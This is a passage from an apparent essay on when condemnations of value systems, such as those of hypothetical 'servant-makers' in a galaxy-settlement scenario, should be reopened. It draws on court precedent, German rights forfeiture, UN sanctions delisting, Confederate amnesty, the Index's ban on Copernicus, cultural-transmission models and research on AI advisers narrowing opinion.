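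In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled both *Roe* and *Casey*. Mississippi had banned most abortions after 15 weeks, and 26 states asked the justices to let each state decide. The majority called *Roe* egregiously wrong from the start and compared it to *Plessy*. It found the rules from *Casey* unworkable because appeals courts kept disagreeing about them, and it gave little weight to the argument that women had planned their lives around the right. The three dissenting justices answered that nothing had changed except the membership of the Court. Schultz, writing before the decision, noted that several presidents had tried for years to appoint justices who would overturn *Roe*.

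Many Americans regard *Roe* as moral progress and *Dobbs* as its reversal. People who think that a fetus has a right to life may see *Dobbs* much as others see *Brown*. The *Dobbs* majority wrote that the Court could not declare any mistaken ruling "permanently exempt from evaluation", because *Plessy* would then still be law. This is a good reason to let later judges reconsider precedents, but it does not show that the judges in *Dobbs* did so well.

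The *Dobbs* majority repeatedly quoted White's dissent from *Roe*, in which he accused his colleagues of exercising "raw judicial power". White also wrote the majority opinion in *Bowers*, which *Lawrence* overruled. Later justices therefore adopted his view in one case and rejected it in the other. Anyone who approves of both *Roe* and *Lawrence* thinks he was wrong in both *Roe* and *Bowers*.

Whether revision helps in the long run depends on how well it separates mistakes from sound rulings. Suppose that each generation of judges corrects a mistaken ruling with probability c and undoes a correct one with probability u. After many generations, the chance that the ruling in force is correct settles at

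c / (c + u),

whatever the first judges decided. If c is 30 percent and u is 10 percent, the result is 75 percent. This is an improvement if the first judges had a 60 percent chance of being right, but a loss if they had a 95 percent chance. For a condemnation that is 99 percent likely to be right, revision helps only if later judges are more than 99 times as likely to correct a mistake as to undo a sound ruling. This is why it makes sense to demand much more from someone who wants to reopen the condemnation of torture than from someone who wants to reopen the case of the joyful servants.

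### Procedures for getting back in

Some laws that exclude people also say how the exclusion can end. Article 18 of Germany's Basic Law, the 1949 constitution, lets the Federal Constitutional Court declare that a person has forfeited freedoms such as speech, assembly or property by abusing them to fight the democratic order. According to DW's *Forfeiting basic rights under the constitution?*, only the federal parliament, the federal government or a state government may ask for this. Six of the eight judges must agree.

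The *Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetz*, the statute that governs Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, allows a forfeiture of basic rights to be shortened, or lifted wholly or partly (text published by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal election authority). The judges can also take away the right to vote and to hold office for as long as the forfeiture lasts. If it lasts longer than a year or has no end date, either side may apply after two years to have it shortened or lifted. The excluded person can apply again a year after each refusal, and the statute does not require new facts. A government that has failed to win a forfeiture needs new facts to try again against the same person.

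Nobody has ever used this route to regain forfeited rights, because nobody has forfeited any. DW reports three cases against four people, all of which failed after years of proceedings. The first, against the former Nazi general Otto Ernst Remer, took eight years. The strict standard and slow court process protected the accused from mistaken exclusion, but they would give little protection against a dangerous, fast-growing movement.

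Germany has found it easier to act against organisations. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2019), the parliament's research service, explains that when an organisation forfeits its rights, its members keep their own unless they are acting for it. The Constitutional Court has also banned two parties, and the law sets out no comparable procedure for lifting a ban. Communists got round their 1956 ban by founding a new party in 1968, which the government let operate. In 2024 the court took a milder step against a far-right party, cutting off its public money for six years (Federal Constitutional Court, *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding*).

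At first, people excluded by the United Nations sanctions list had no proper appeal. Security Council resolution 1267, from 1999, imposed sanctions on the Taliban, and the Council soon extended them to al-Qaida. A committee of the Council's fifteen members decides by consensus whom to list, and every country must then freeze that person's assets and refuse them entry. Originally, a listed person needed a government to petition on their behalf. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman listed in October 2001, sued in Europe instead. In 2008 the European Union's highest court ruled in his favour, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him.

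In December 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson whom a listed person can petition directly. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments for about four months, spends about two months in dialogue with the petitioner, and then reports to the committee. The Ombudsperson considers whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, so a petitioner who has changed can succeed without showing that the committee was wrong at the time. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members vote to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The WTO adopts its rulings in much the same way.

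Kadi came off the list in October 2012. Most completed requests for removal have succeeded, and in the procedure's first ten years the committee never overrode a recommendation to remove a name. The high success rate may mean that governments added names carelessly after September 2001, or that mainly people with strong cases apply. The procedure depends on one official, and when the post was vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018, nobody could decide new cases. The procedure does not cover the other UN sanctions lists, which since 2011 have included the one for the Taliban.

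### What the readmitted Confederates did

Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution (1868) barred people from state and federal office if they had sworn as officials to support the Constitution and then joined the rebellion of the Confederacy, the slaveholding states that lost the Civil War. Congress could lift the bar by a two-thirds vote of each house. At first it did so for named individuals, many of whom had shown that they accepted the new order. In 1868 it readmitted James Longstreet, a Confederate general who had become a Republican. In 1874 he commanded a force that included Black militiamen against a white supremacist uprising in New Orleans.

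In May 1872 Congress passed the Amnesty Act, which readmitted perhaps 150,000 people at once and left out only a few hundred who had held the most senior federal posts. Republicans wanted to win back voters before the November election, and many thought that the exclusion kept resentment alive. Senator Charles Sumner tried to attach a civil rights law to the amnesty, but the combined bill did not get a two-thirds vote, and Congress then passed the amnesty alone.

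Alexander Stephens, the former vice-president of the Confederacy, returned to the House of Representatives in 1873. In 1861 he had said that the Confederate government's cornerstone was the "great truth" that Black people were not the equals of whites. In January 1874 he spoke against Sumner's civil rights bill, and Robert Elliott, a Black congressman from South Carolina, answered him the next day.

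Wade Hampton, a Confederate general, became governor of South Carolina after the 1876 election, in which armed white clubs called Red Shirts attacked and intimidated Black voters. He promised to respect Black citizens' rights and appointed some to office. But his party passed an election law in 1882 that kept many Black citizens from voting, and a new state constitution in 1895 took the vote away from most of the rest.

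The amnesty did not cause all of this. Section 3 had never covered white supremacists who had held no office before the war, and Southern whites had used violence against Black voters well before 1872. The federal government also stopped using troops to protect Black voters. Still, Congress gave power back to a whole class of people without asking what they intended to do with it, and it dropped the one condition that would have protected those they had enslaved. The two-thirds requirement did not prevent this, because by 1872 the side that had imposed the exclusion was tired of the subject and wanted something in return for ending it.

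| | Article 18 in Germany | UN sanctions list under resolution 1267 | Section 3 in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the exclusion | Six of eight judges | Fifteen states by consensus | The Constitution itself, by category |
| Who lifts it | The court, after two years | The Ombudsperson, unless all fifteen states object or one refers the case to the Council | Two-thirds of each house of Congress |
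| What matters when lifting it | The judges' discretion | Whether there is a credible basis today | Whatever Congress likes |
| Record | Never imposed | Most completed requests succeed | Nearly everyone back within four years |

### Are some condemnations settled for good?

Legal scholars call a few rulings "super precedents" because they are so basic that nobody could realistically overturn them. The Court has no rule against challenging them, but lawyers see no point in trying. The condemnation of slavery is similarly secure in ethics.

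But the feeling that a question is settled is a poor guide. Chief Justice Warren Burger supported *Bowers* by appealing to "millennia of moral teaching", and the Court abandoned the ruling 17 years later. A better test is whether anyone can point to a victim. Hardwick's accusers could not, but torture has an obvious victim. People disagree about whether the fetus is a victim of abortion, and the *Dobbs* majority used that point to distinguish *Roe* from the rulings on contraception and same-sex relationships.

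By this test, the condemnation of a creed that practices torture is about as settled as a moral judgment can be. The condemnation of joyful servants is less settled, because minds designed never to complain would be silent whether or not they were wronged. Later judges are most likely to see something earlier judges missed in disputes about who counts as a victim, but those are also the disputes where revision can most easily go wrong.

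The comparison with courts fails in one important respect. A court that overrules a precedent can later reverse itself, so even people who think *Dobbs* a terrible mistake can hope to see it overturned. But no court can undo the settlement of a galaxy, so an appeal against an exclusion may lead to a decision that no one can reverse.

### What an appeal should require

Four kinds of grounds for appeal seem worth hearing. The appellants might bring new facts, such as reports from observers who had watched a few hundred licensed servants for decades. They might show that a premise of the original judgment was false, as the lawyers in *Brown* did. A later decision might contradict the exclusion, for instance if judges had accepted people whom natural selection had made to love serving, a comparison Petersen himself makes. Or the group might have changed its values, which the UN procedure would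 count in its favour.

Other changes should not count, such as the servant-makers gaining followers by building them, gaining power by growing faster, or new judges simply finding the old reasoning weak. To guard against overruling on these grounds, a rule could require judges to name the premise they reject and explain why the original judges should have rejected it too. This would not have prevented *Dobbs*, where the majority criticised *Roe* in detail, but it would give the public something specific to check.

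American courts hear only people with a concrete injury, so Plessy's committee had to arrange his arrest to bring its case. That rule would shut out a value system with no living followers and prevent anyone from speaking for servants who do not exist yet. The UN list suggests a more generous rule, under which an excluded group can file directly, without a sponsor. Others should be able to file too, including the groups that imposed the exclusion and the inspectors who enforce it, since the Supreme Court often learns from lower courts' criticism that a ruling is failing.

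The bar can differ by stage. The Supreme Court agrees to hear a case if four of its nine justices want to, but needs five to decide it. Judges could likewise make it easy to reopen an exclusion and hard to release a share. The model of a hold gives rough figures. If the stakes are the same as before, the inquiry approves 60 percent of acceptable views and no abhorrent ones, and the risk of breakout is 1 percent, then each policy is best over a certain range.

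| Chance that the view is acceptable | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 3% | Exclude |
| 3% to 71% | Hold |
| Above about 71% | Give it a share |

If an abhorrent view would do ten times as much harm, the two boundaries move to about 16 and 96 percent. So the servant-makers would only need to show that their view has a modest chance of being right to move from exclusion to a hold, but they would need much stronger evidence to get the galaxy.

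The two thresholds differ because judges can reverse a hold but cannot undo the settlement of a galaxy. The gap is not meant to favor the earlier decision. If judges required 71 percent even to reopen a case, two equally plausible views could be treated differently only because an earlier generation had condemned one of them. The same reasoning supports a high threshold for a final exclusion, as in Germany, but a low one for putting a view on hold while someone investigates it.

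Reliance on an earlier ruling deserves less weight here than in court. If other groups have already settled the galaxy, judges can give the excluded group a different one, provided they kept some in reserve. Without a reserve, the appeal would always fail because of the settlers' reliance, and groups would have a reason to settle quickly.

Repeat appeals also need a limit. Suppose again that only one view in ten is acceptable, and that the strict inquiry described earlier approves 40 percent of acceptable views and 1 percent of abhorrent ones. If hearings were independent, one would be worth 3.1 units before costs, and three would be worth 5.2 because they would correct more wrongful exclusions. Beyond that the value falls, because a single mistaken approval is enough to admit an abhorrent view, and twelve hearings would be worse than no appeals at all. Real hearings are not independent,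 because judges who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistake, so later hearings would usually do less good and less harm than these figures suggest. Germany can allow a fresh application every year because restoring somebody's right to publish is easy to reverse. Giving a group a galaxy would be harder to reverse, so a group that has lost should have to present something new before it can appeal again.

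A successful appeal does not have to restore everything at once. The German court can lift part of a forfeiture, and Congress could have made readmission conditional on civil rights. If the servant-makers won a first appeal, judges could let them create a few thousand more servants, provided every servant was free to leave and inspectors could visit at any time. No one would settle the galaxy until a second panel had read the inspectors' reports.

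## How exclusion silences those who could contest it

An exclusion can be appealed only if somebody is able to bring the appeal. In the 58 years between *Plessy* and *Brown*, opponents of segregation could hire lawyers, raise money and publish their arguments. Supporters of an excluded value system may lose these means one after another, until nobody can argue for it.

Suppose the other groups refuse the servant-makers a galaxy but leave them free to speak. Donors lose interest in a cause with no prospects, so the servant-makers can no longer pay for research or lawyers. Publishers and universities move on to livelier disputes. Parents who admire the idea see that their children will do better with other opinions, and few outsiders convert to a view they seldom hear anyone defend. Eventually nobody maintains the old designs or the observers' reports. When judges reopen the question a century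 later, they can read only the opponents' summaries, and they confirm the exclusion because nobody can tell them what the summaries left out.

Everyone in this story might act honestly. The judges could truthfully report that opposition had died away and take this as a sign that the exclusion was correct.

In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill credit much past moral progress to mistreated groups that protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. They contrast these groups with chickens, which can do none of this. Exclusion can bring people closer to the chickens' position by making it harder for them to do these things.

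### The arithmetic of dying out

Economists have a simple model of how views pass from one generation to the next. Biologists and anthropologists devised it in the 1980s, and Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, developed it for economics. Each adult has one child. A parent who holds view *a* passes it on directly with probability τa, and a parent who holds the rival view *b* passes that on with probability τb. A child who does not take after the parent copies an adult picked at random. If a fraction q of the population holds view *a*, that fraction changes in one generation by

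Δq = q(1 − q)(τa − τb).

Suppose 10 percent of people hold a view and pass it on to 30 percent of their children, while other parents pass on their own views to 50 percent of theirs. Of every 1,000 children, 100 have parents who hold the view. Thirty of them learn it at home, and seven of the other 70 copy it from another adult. Of the 900 children from other families, 450 follow their parents, and 45 of the rest pick up the view from someone outside the family. That makes 82 children, so the view has fallen to 8.2 percent. The formula gives the same drop: 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.018.

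More than half of the 82 are converts. If the exclusion kept the view out of schools and public life so thoroughly that no child from another family adopted it, τb would in effect be 1, and the view would fall to 3.7 percent in one generation. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which parents decide how hard to try.

| Generations | Weaker transmission (0.3 against 0.5) | No converts (0.3 against 1) | Parents choose their effort |
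|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 3.7% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 10 | 1.2% | About one in a million | 45% |

If the view were only put at a disadvantage, it would take 22 generations, or about 550 years, before fewer than one person in a thousand held it, compared with five generations under a ban on conversion.

The last column shows why many minorities have not died out. As Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, explain, parents in a majority can relax, because their children will probably pick up the majority's view from neighbours anyway. Minority parents have to work at it. If ΔV measures how much a parent minds a child adopting the other view, the parent's success rate is (1 − q)ΔV, where q is now the share of people who agree with that parent. The population then settles at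 a mixture in which view *a* has the share

q* = ΔVa / (ΔVa + ΔVb).

When both sides care equally, a view held by 10 percent grows towards half. In an earlier survey, *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, Bisin and Verdier cite widespread evidence that ethnic and religious traits survive across generations, which the simple version of the model, with fixed rates, cannot explain.

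Harassment alone may therefore fail to eliminate a view. If a ban made minority parents' efforts only a tenth as effective, about 9 percent of the population would still hold the view in the model. But the model assumes that parents judge their children's lives by their own values and so always want children who share them. A believer who expects her son to lose his job over his faith may prefer that he grow up without it, and then ΔVa shrinks too.

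A view can also survive while its holders forget most of what it taught. In 1917 Samuel Schwarz, a Jewish mining engineer from Poland, found families in Belmonte, Portugal, who had practised Judaism in secret since the forced conversions of the 1490s. Women had passed on the prayers by heart. The families had no Hebrew books, knew hardly any Hebrew beyond one name of God, and believed they were the last Jews in the world. Four centuries of effort by parents had kept the families loyal to Judaism, but they could hardly have defended Jewish law before a learned court.

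The people who understand both sides may disappear first. Bisin and Verdier describe a model by Wu and Zhang with two extreme camps and a moderate one between them. If people at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they mind the moderates, the moderates eventually vanish, because they have the least reason to insist that their children agree with them. Judges hearing an appeal from the servant-makers would particularly need moderates, such as someone who thinks servitude is acceptable under strict conditions.

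### Until corrected

The Catholic Church kept an Index of Prohibited Books from the middle of the sixteenth century until 1966. It banned some books outright and others only *donec corrigatur* ("until corrected"). The second kind of ban was revisable in principle, since a book could circulate again once someone had removed the errors.

Nicolaus Copernicus died in 1543, the year his *De revolutionibus* was published, arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun. In 1616 eleven advisers to the Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy, all called the idea of a motionless Sun at the centre of the world foolish and heretical. According to Wolters's *The Silence of the Wolves*, the Congregation of the Index then suspended Copernicus's book until it was corrected. It also banned outright a work by the friar Paolo Foscarini and every other book teaching the same doctrine. Authors could often defend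 or revise a suspect book, but Copernicus could not because he had died 73 years earlier.

The Congregation had to write the corrections itself. The phrase "until corrected" was a standard formula, but Gingerich (1981), in *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus*, reports that this was the only time the Congregation announced specific changes. A report prepared for the cardinals argued that the Church needed the book for its calendar, and that cutting out the Earth's motion would destroy the book. It recommended turning the assertions of that motion into hypotheses instead.

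The list of 1620, which the Vatican Observatory gives in full, does this phrase by phrase. It changes "demonstration" to "hypothesis" in the title of the chapter on the Earth's three motions. It also cuts Copernicus's remark, at the end of another chapter, that the vast universe is the Almighty's work, apparently because the remark made God seem to endorse the system. Astronomers could calculate with a moving Earth but could not maintain that the Earth moved. Judges would put the servant-makers in the same position if they allowed books that treated willing servitude as a thought experiment and banned books that recommended it.

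The 1616 suspension of *De revolutionibus* largely failed as censorship. Gingerich examined nearly every surviving sixteenth-century copy and found corrections in 33 of about 400 in Europe. Owners corrected roughly 60 percent of the copies in Italy, but few elsewhere and none in Spain or Portugal. He thinks the suspension mostly gave Copernicus free publicity, and that Galileo's trial in 1633 did far more damage, including ending creative science in Italy for several generations. A printer in Amsterdam issued a new edition in 1617, but according to a Polish history of the book's editions, nobody printed it again until the second half of the nineteenth century.

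The idea survived because the Church's power did not reach places like Amsterdam. If every group enforced an exclusion across all reachable galaxies, there would be no such place.

Undoing the decision took much longer than making it. A new Index in 1758 dropped the general ban on books about a moving Earth but kept the entries for Copernicus, Foscarini, Kepler, Galileo and the theologian Diego de Zúñiga, according to Palumbo's *…that the Earth moves and the Sun stands still*. In 1819 Filippo Anfossi, the official in charge of licensing books in Rome, cited the decree of 1616 when he refused permission for an astronomy textbook by the priest and professor Giuseppe Settele. James Bradley had detected the Earth's motion in the light of the stars ninety years earlier.

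Maurizio Olivieri, a senior official of the Inquisition, took Settele's side and advised him to petition the pope. In August 1820 Pius VII ruled that Catholics were free to affirm the Earth's motion. Casanovas, in *Giuseppe Settele and the final annulment of the decree of 1616*, credits Settele with insisting, because he could easily have got permission by writing "supposing the earth moves". The 1835 edition of the Index was the first to leave Copernicus out, 219 years after the suspension.

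Settele had a post in Rome, an ally inside the institution that had imposed the ban, and the agreement of the world's astronomers. The post and the ally would probably not have been enough without the astronomers' agreement. Observations can't vindicate a moral view the way they can an astronomical one, so people who defend a moral view depend much more on others defending it too.

### What persecution did to Spain

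The Spanish Inquisition enforced Catholic belief from 1478 to 1834. In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) gathered records of 67,521 trials and estimated that the Inquisition held about 136,000 in total, or only about 380 a year for all of Spain. Most people never faced a tribunal, but neighbours and relatives could denounce anyone in secret, and the tribunals announced sentences at large public ceremonies so that others would take notice.

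The Inquisition funded itself through fines and confiscated property, so its victims financed the persecution. It was five times as active in Castilian towns that had a hospital in the early sixteenth century, which suggests the towns were fairly rich. It was also especially suspicious of educated people. By targeting the wealthy and the educated, it weakened the people best able to contest it.

Drelichman and colleagues measured how active the Inquisition was in each town by the share of years in which it tried at least one local person. They estimated present-day incomes from satellite images of lights at night. Median income is now about €19,450 per person in towns with no recorded trials, and below €18,000 in towns where the Inquisition was active in more than three years out of four. The share of people with at least a high-school education is 2.7 percentage points lower in towns with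 trials in half of all years than in similar towns with none. People in heavily persecuted places also trust others slightly less and go to church more often.

Higher church attendance matters most for exclusion because, if the Inquisition caused it, people in the places it persecuted most are now somewhat closer to the persecutors' outlook. A later assembly drawn from those towns would be poorly suited to judge the people the Inquisition condemned. Lower trust would also hurt an appeal, because people who fear informers are reluctant to join unpopular causes.

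Drelichman and colleagues do not claim to have strictly proved causation. Controlling for early hospitals cuts the estimated effect on income by a third and on church attendance by about half, so wealth and local history explain part of the pattern. The study is also indirect evidence about silencing, because it measures the whole population and not whether the condemned beliefs survived.

*Endogenous dynamics of denunciation* traces who named whom in a single trial as an inquisitor summoned witnesses, recalled them and checked their stories. As the pressure rose, witnesses named people socially closer to them, although they still resisted naming relatives. A group that goes through this can no longer rely on the friendships it might have used to organise its defence.

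### When the excluded come to agree

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon Church) openly taught polygamy in the nineteenth century. Federal pressure against the practice followed much of the sequence described above. An 1882 law took the vote and the right to hold office from polygamists. An 1887 law dissolved the Church as a legal corporation and let the government seize most of its property, and courts sent more than a thousand men to prison. In 1890, a few months after the Supreme Court upheld the seizure, the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced the end of new plural marriages, a decision he attributed to divine revelation.

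Moorhouse and MacAskill call the revelation convenient and use the case to show that pressure to conform outwardly often changes what people believe. Within about fifteen years the Church was expelling members who took new plural wives. In a 2011 Pew survey, 86 percent of American Mormons said polygamy was morally wrong, and 2 percent said it was acceptable.

Mormon leaders had the standing to ask the courts to reconsider the ban on polygamy at any time in the past century, but they had stopped wanting to. The few members who still believed in polygamy left the church or lost their membership. In 1953 Arizona police raided one of their settlements and took more than 200 children into state custody. Most of the families reunited within about two years, and their community kept growing, much as Bisin and Verdier's account of determined minority parents would predict.

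None of this shows that the government was wrong. Polygamous communities have married off girls very young, and many people would count the change as moral progress. But later agreement is weak evidence either way. Suppose the chance that descendants come to accept an exclusion is 95 percent if it was right and 90 percent if it was wrong, because pressure produces acceptance in both cases. Someone who was 70 percent sure that the exclusion was right should become only 71 percent sure after learning that the descendants accept it.

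So judges should not count the servant-makers' grandchildren as witnesses against them merely because the grandchildren have abandoned the idea, since their reasons would matter. A grandson who changed his mind after studying the observers' reports would be worth listening to, but one who had never heard the case for servitude would add nothing.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

In the transmission model, children who do not follow their parents copy a random adult, who holds the minority view one time in ten. If these children instead asked an AI system that always gave the majority's answer, the minority view would survive only among the 30 percent of the minority's children who learned it at home. It would fall from 10 percent to 3 percent in one generation, slightly faster than in the "No converts" column of the table. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems narrow opinion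 in a similar way.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, start with a mathematical model. Many people try to estimate some quantity, and each also consults an AI adviser that learns from what they all believe. A user takes the adviser's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats the user's own opinion. The user becomes more confident, the adviser learns this confidence, and the loop continues. With N − 1 users, where λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each user and λ₂ how much each user trusts the adviser, the group is certain to settle on a false answer if

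(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. Below it, everyone eventually finds the truth. Staying below it looks almost impossible with a billion users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people give each voice less weight as a group grows.

They also used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people who held opinions taken from an online debating forum and consulted an adviser with access to everybody's views. After 200 rounds on each of four topics, opinions had bunched near one end of the scale. The simulated people had been told how far to trust the adviser and could not look for new facts, so the result shows what the loop can do under conditions that favour it.

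The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of records from about 167,000 people who used a ChatGPT mirror site. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward when the site switched to newer versions of the models. But over the whole year, variety shrank among users of GPT-4 and grew among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, it declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and do not know what caused the drops.

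More recent work suggests that the design of the system matters a great deal. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in simulated groups, a language model told to be neutral weakened echo chambers and drew extreme opinions towards the middle. Qiu and colleagues saw the opposite, with opinions bunching at the ends, but either effect leaves fewer people who agree with a small group's unpopular view. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people using a biased AI system to write or edit their messages to each other, and shows that repeated exchange amplifies the bias.

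*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which participants revised stories in a network. Groups made up only of AI systems lost variety, while groups that mixed people and AI systems kept more of it. Other experiments found early signs that mixed groups end up less polarised. Nearly all of this research covers everyday opinions over short periods, and none of it follows an excluded moral view over a generation.

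### Keeping a lost argument alive

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, records the opinions of lone dissenters even though the law follows the majority. One reason it gives, in *Eduyot* 1:5, is that a later court may want to rely on them. Otherwise, a court can overturn an earlier court's ruling only if it is greater "in wisdom and in number". Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5* interprets the two rules together to mean that a recorded dissent lets a later court change the law without surpassing the earlier court. Dissents in American courts have helped later judges in a similar way, although those judges did not formally need a dissent to change the law.

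In the next paragraph of the Mishnah, Rabbi Judah gives the opposite reason. He thought that scribes recorded a rejected opinion so that anyone who later cited it would learn that the sages had already refuted it. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6* notes the irony that Rabbi Judah's own view survives as a minority opinion. His point still applies to the servant-makers, because later judges could use a record of their defeat as a reason not to listen to them.

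A record is also useful only if people take it seriously. *Eduyot* tells of Akavya ben Mahalalel, who refused to give up four rulings even when his colleagues offered him high office to do so. On his deathbed he told his son to abandon them. A traditional commentary explains that Akavya had learned the rulings from many teachers, whereas his son had heard them only from him and ought to follow the majority. So the text of the rulings survived, but nobody was left with good reason to hold them.

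Judges could appoint somebody to speak for the absent side. From 1587, a Catholic official nicknamed the devil's advocate argued against each proposed saint, until John Paul II greatly reduced the role in 1983. An advocate who doesn't believe the case may argue it badly. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing someone playing the part.

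An AI system could argue for a forgotten view indefinitely, but present models tend towards similar opinions. *More Is Not More* (2026) tested seven models on 100 open-ended questions. Giving a model a simple role to play widened the range of its answers, but further biographical detail added little and sometimes narrowed the range. Different ways of having several models talk to each other produced largely different opinions. Judges would therefore do better to use several of these arrangements than to keep refining one role, though none would recover an argument that had been lost from the records.

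Archives prevent that, as long as someone can still read them. In 1562 the friar Diego de Landa burned Maya books in Yucatán, and only four Maya books are known to survive. Scholars could not read the script properly until the second half of the twentieth century, when they used Landa's notes on it. The servant-makers' archive would need people to teach others how to read it, and it should not depend on one building or one government.

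The most reliable remedy is probably to pay people who actually hold the excluded view. A funded reserve would give them money, but no galaxy, to study the view, teach it and bring appeals. Suppose each advocate has an even chance of training a successor. A single line of advocates then has a 94 percent chance of ending within four generations. If the reserve keeps ten posts and refills them all in each generation from whatever successors there are, that chance falls to about 0.4 percent, though one purge could still remove all ten advocates.

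In the earlier model, a hold was worth 5 units when the inquiry recognised 60 percent of acceptable views, and nothing when it recognised only 10 percent. If the loss of advocates halved that rate each generation, it would fall from 60 to 7.5 percent in three generations, and the hold would no longer be worth keeping. Judges could therefore sensibly spend up to 5 percent of the value of the share on preventing the decline.

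Funding an institution to defend a view doesn't guarantee that it will keep defending it. In 1805 Harvard gave its endowed chair of divinity to a liberal, and orthodox Calvinists founded Andover Theological Seminary in protest. They made its professors reaffirm a fixed creed every five years. By the 1880s some professors were in open dispute over that creed, and in 1908 the seminary moved to Cambridge and affiliated with Harvard. A reserve for the servant-makers could drift in the same way, or its staff could come to prefer keeping the grievance alive to getting it heard. Letting the believers choose the staff would reduce the first risk but do little about the second.

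### Views too dangerous to keep

Some people would object to preserving certain views at all. A creed that endorses torture might win new followers if someone maintained its arguments, and its victims would be right to ask why they should pay for that. Every remedy also adds to the risk of breakout, because paid advocates can recruit and a well-run school for a cruel creed would be a political movement with guaranteed funding.

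The usual reply is that librarians can keep a text without promoting it, add the evidence against it, and ask readers to explain why they want it. Germany has tried something similar with Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. After 1945 the state of Bavaria held the copyright and used it to block German reprints. When the copyright ran out at the end of 2015, historians in Munich published an edition with about 3,500 critical notes, which sold some 85,000 copies in its first year. Old copies had been available throughout the reprint ban, but they lacked these notes.

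The contents of an archive matter as much as access to it. Judges need the argument for cruelty to reconsider a moral question, but they don't need a working design for a mind that suffers, so they could destroy or seal the design without making an appeal any harder. It also helps to keep the victims' testimony beside the creed, since a later reader who had only the creed's own account would be as badly informed as judges who had only its opponents' summaries.

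Digital minds blur the distinction between an archive and a platform. A stored copy of a believer is a record until somebody runs it, and then it is a believer who can recruit others and make more copies. Archivists could freely preserve the servant-makers' books and recorded debates, but they would need the judges' permission to run a stored mind and would have to limit the number of copies.

The remedies can also vary with the view. For the torture creed, a sealed archive with no salaries would be enough, because the chance that the creed is right is too small to justify more. The servant-makers have a much better case for paid advocates. The few hundred licensed servants would also be witnesses, provided that observers recorded the opinions of those who came to resent their work as carefully as the opinions of those who stayed happy.

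## Binding later generations to keep the question open

The archive, the paid advocates and the right to appeal all depend on rules that a later majority can repeal. Suppose the groups dividing the future agree that no exclusion is ever final, but a century later a faction that detests the servant-makers controls most of the votes and abolishes appeals. Every exclusion then in force becomes final. To prevent this, the founders have to make at least one rule hard to change, the rule that exclusions can be revised. But then they are deciding something for people who had no say, which they hoped to avoid.

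In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was 444 to 94, well over the two-thirds that the constitution required for amendments. But the government had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and storm troopers stood in the chamber. The Act was due to expire after four years, but parliament, which by 1937 contained only one party, renewed it.

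### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, orders them to ignore any later plea for release, and stops their ears with wax. Philosophers call this precommitment, a decision to limit one's own, or one's successors', later choices. Spinoza applied the story to constitutions in the seventeenth century. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes a passage in which Spinoza approves of kings who tell their judges to disregard even a royal command that breaks established law.

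Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, had popularized the comparison in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. On his account, people bind themselves when they decide to change something in the world outside their heads in order to make a later decision more likely. A smoker binds himself by refusing to buy another packet, but not by merely resolving to be strong. Elster suggested that democracies do something similar through independent central banks and elections at fixed intervals.

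In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster took much of this back. He cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this goes too far but is nearer the truth than the Ulysses story. In 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the French constituent assembly was meeting. The assembly then restricted the king, rather than itself, through the constitution of 1791, which forbade him to bring a regiment within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless it asked. A majority can also bind its future opponents. If 51 percent of an assembly favour some rule but expect to be outnumbered soon, they can write it into the constitution and require 67 percent to remove it.

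Elster also doubts that a society has any means of binding itself. A person can deposit money in a bank that will not return it for a year, but apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, nothing outside a society can hold it to its commitments. People who are determined enough can always act outside the constitution, and binding them too tightly can even provoke them. Tocqueville, who helped to draft the French constitution of 1848, compared his countrymen to lunatics whom one must not tie up because the restraint might enrage them.

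Seip's remark is a useful test for any proposed restraint. The other groups bind only the servant-makers when they write the servant-makers' exclusion into a permanent constitution, but when they protect the right to appeal, the strong bind themselves for the benefit of the weak. Such self-binding is less common, but Elster counts Hungary's decision in 1989–90 to create a powerful constitutional court, which could strike down parliament's laws, as an explicit example.

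### Can a people tie itself to a mast?

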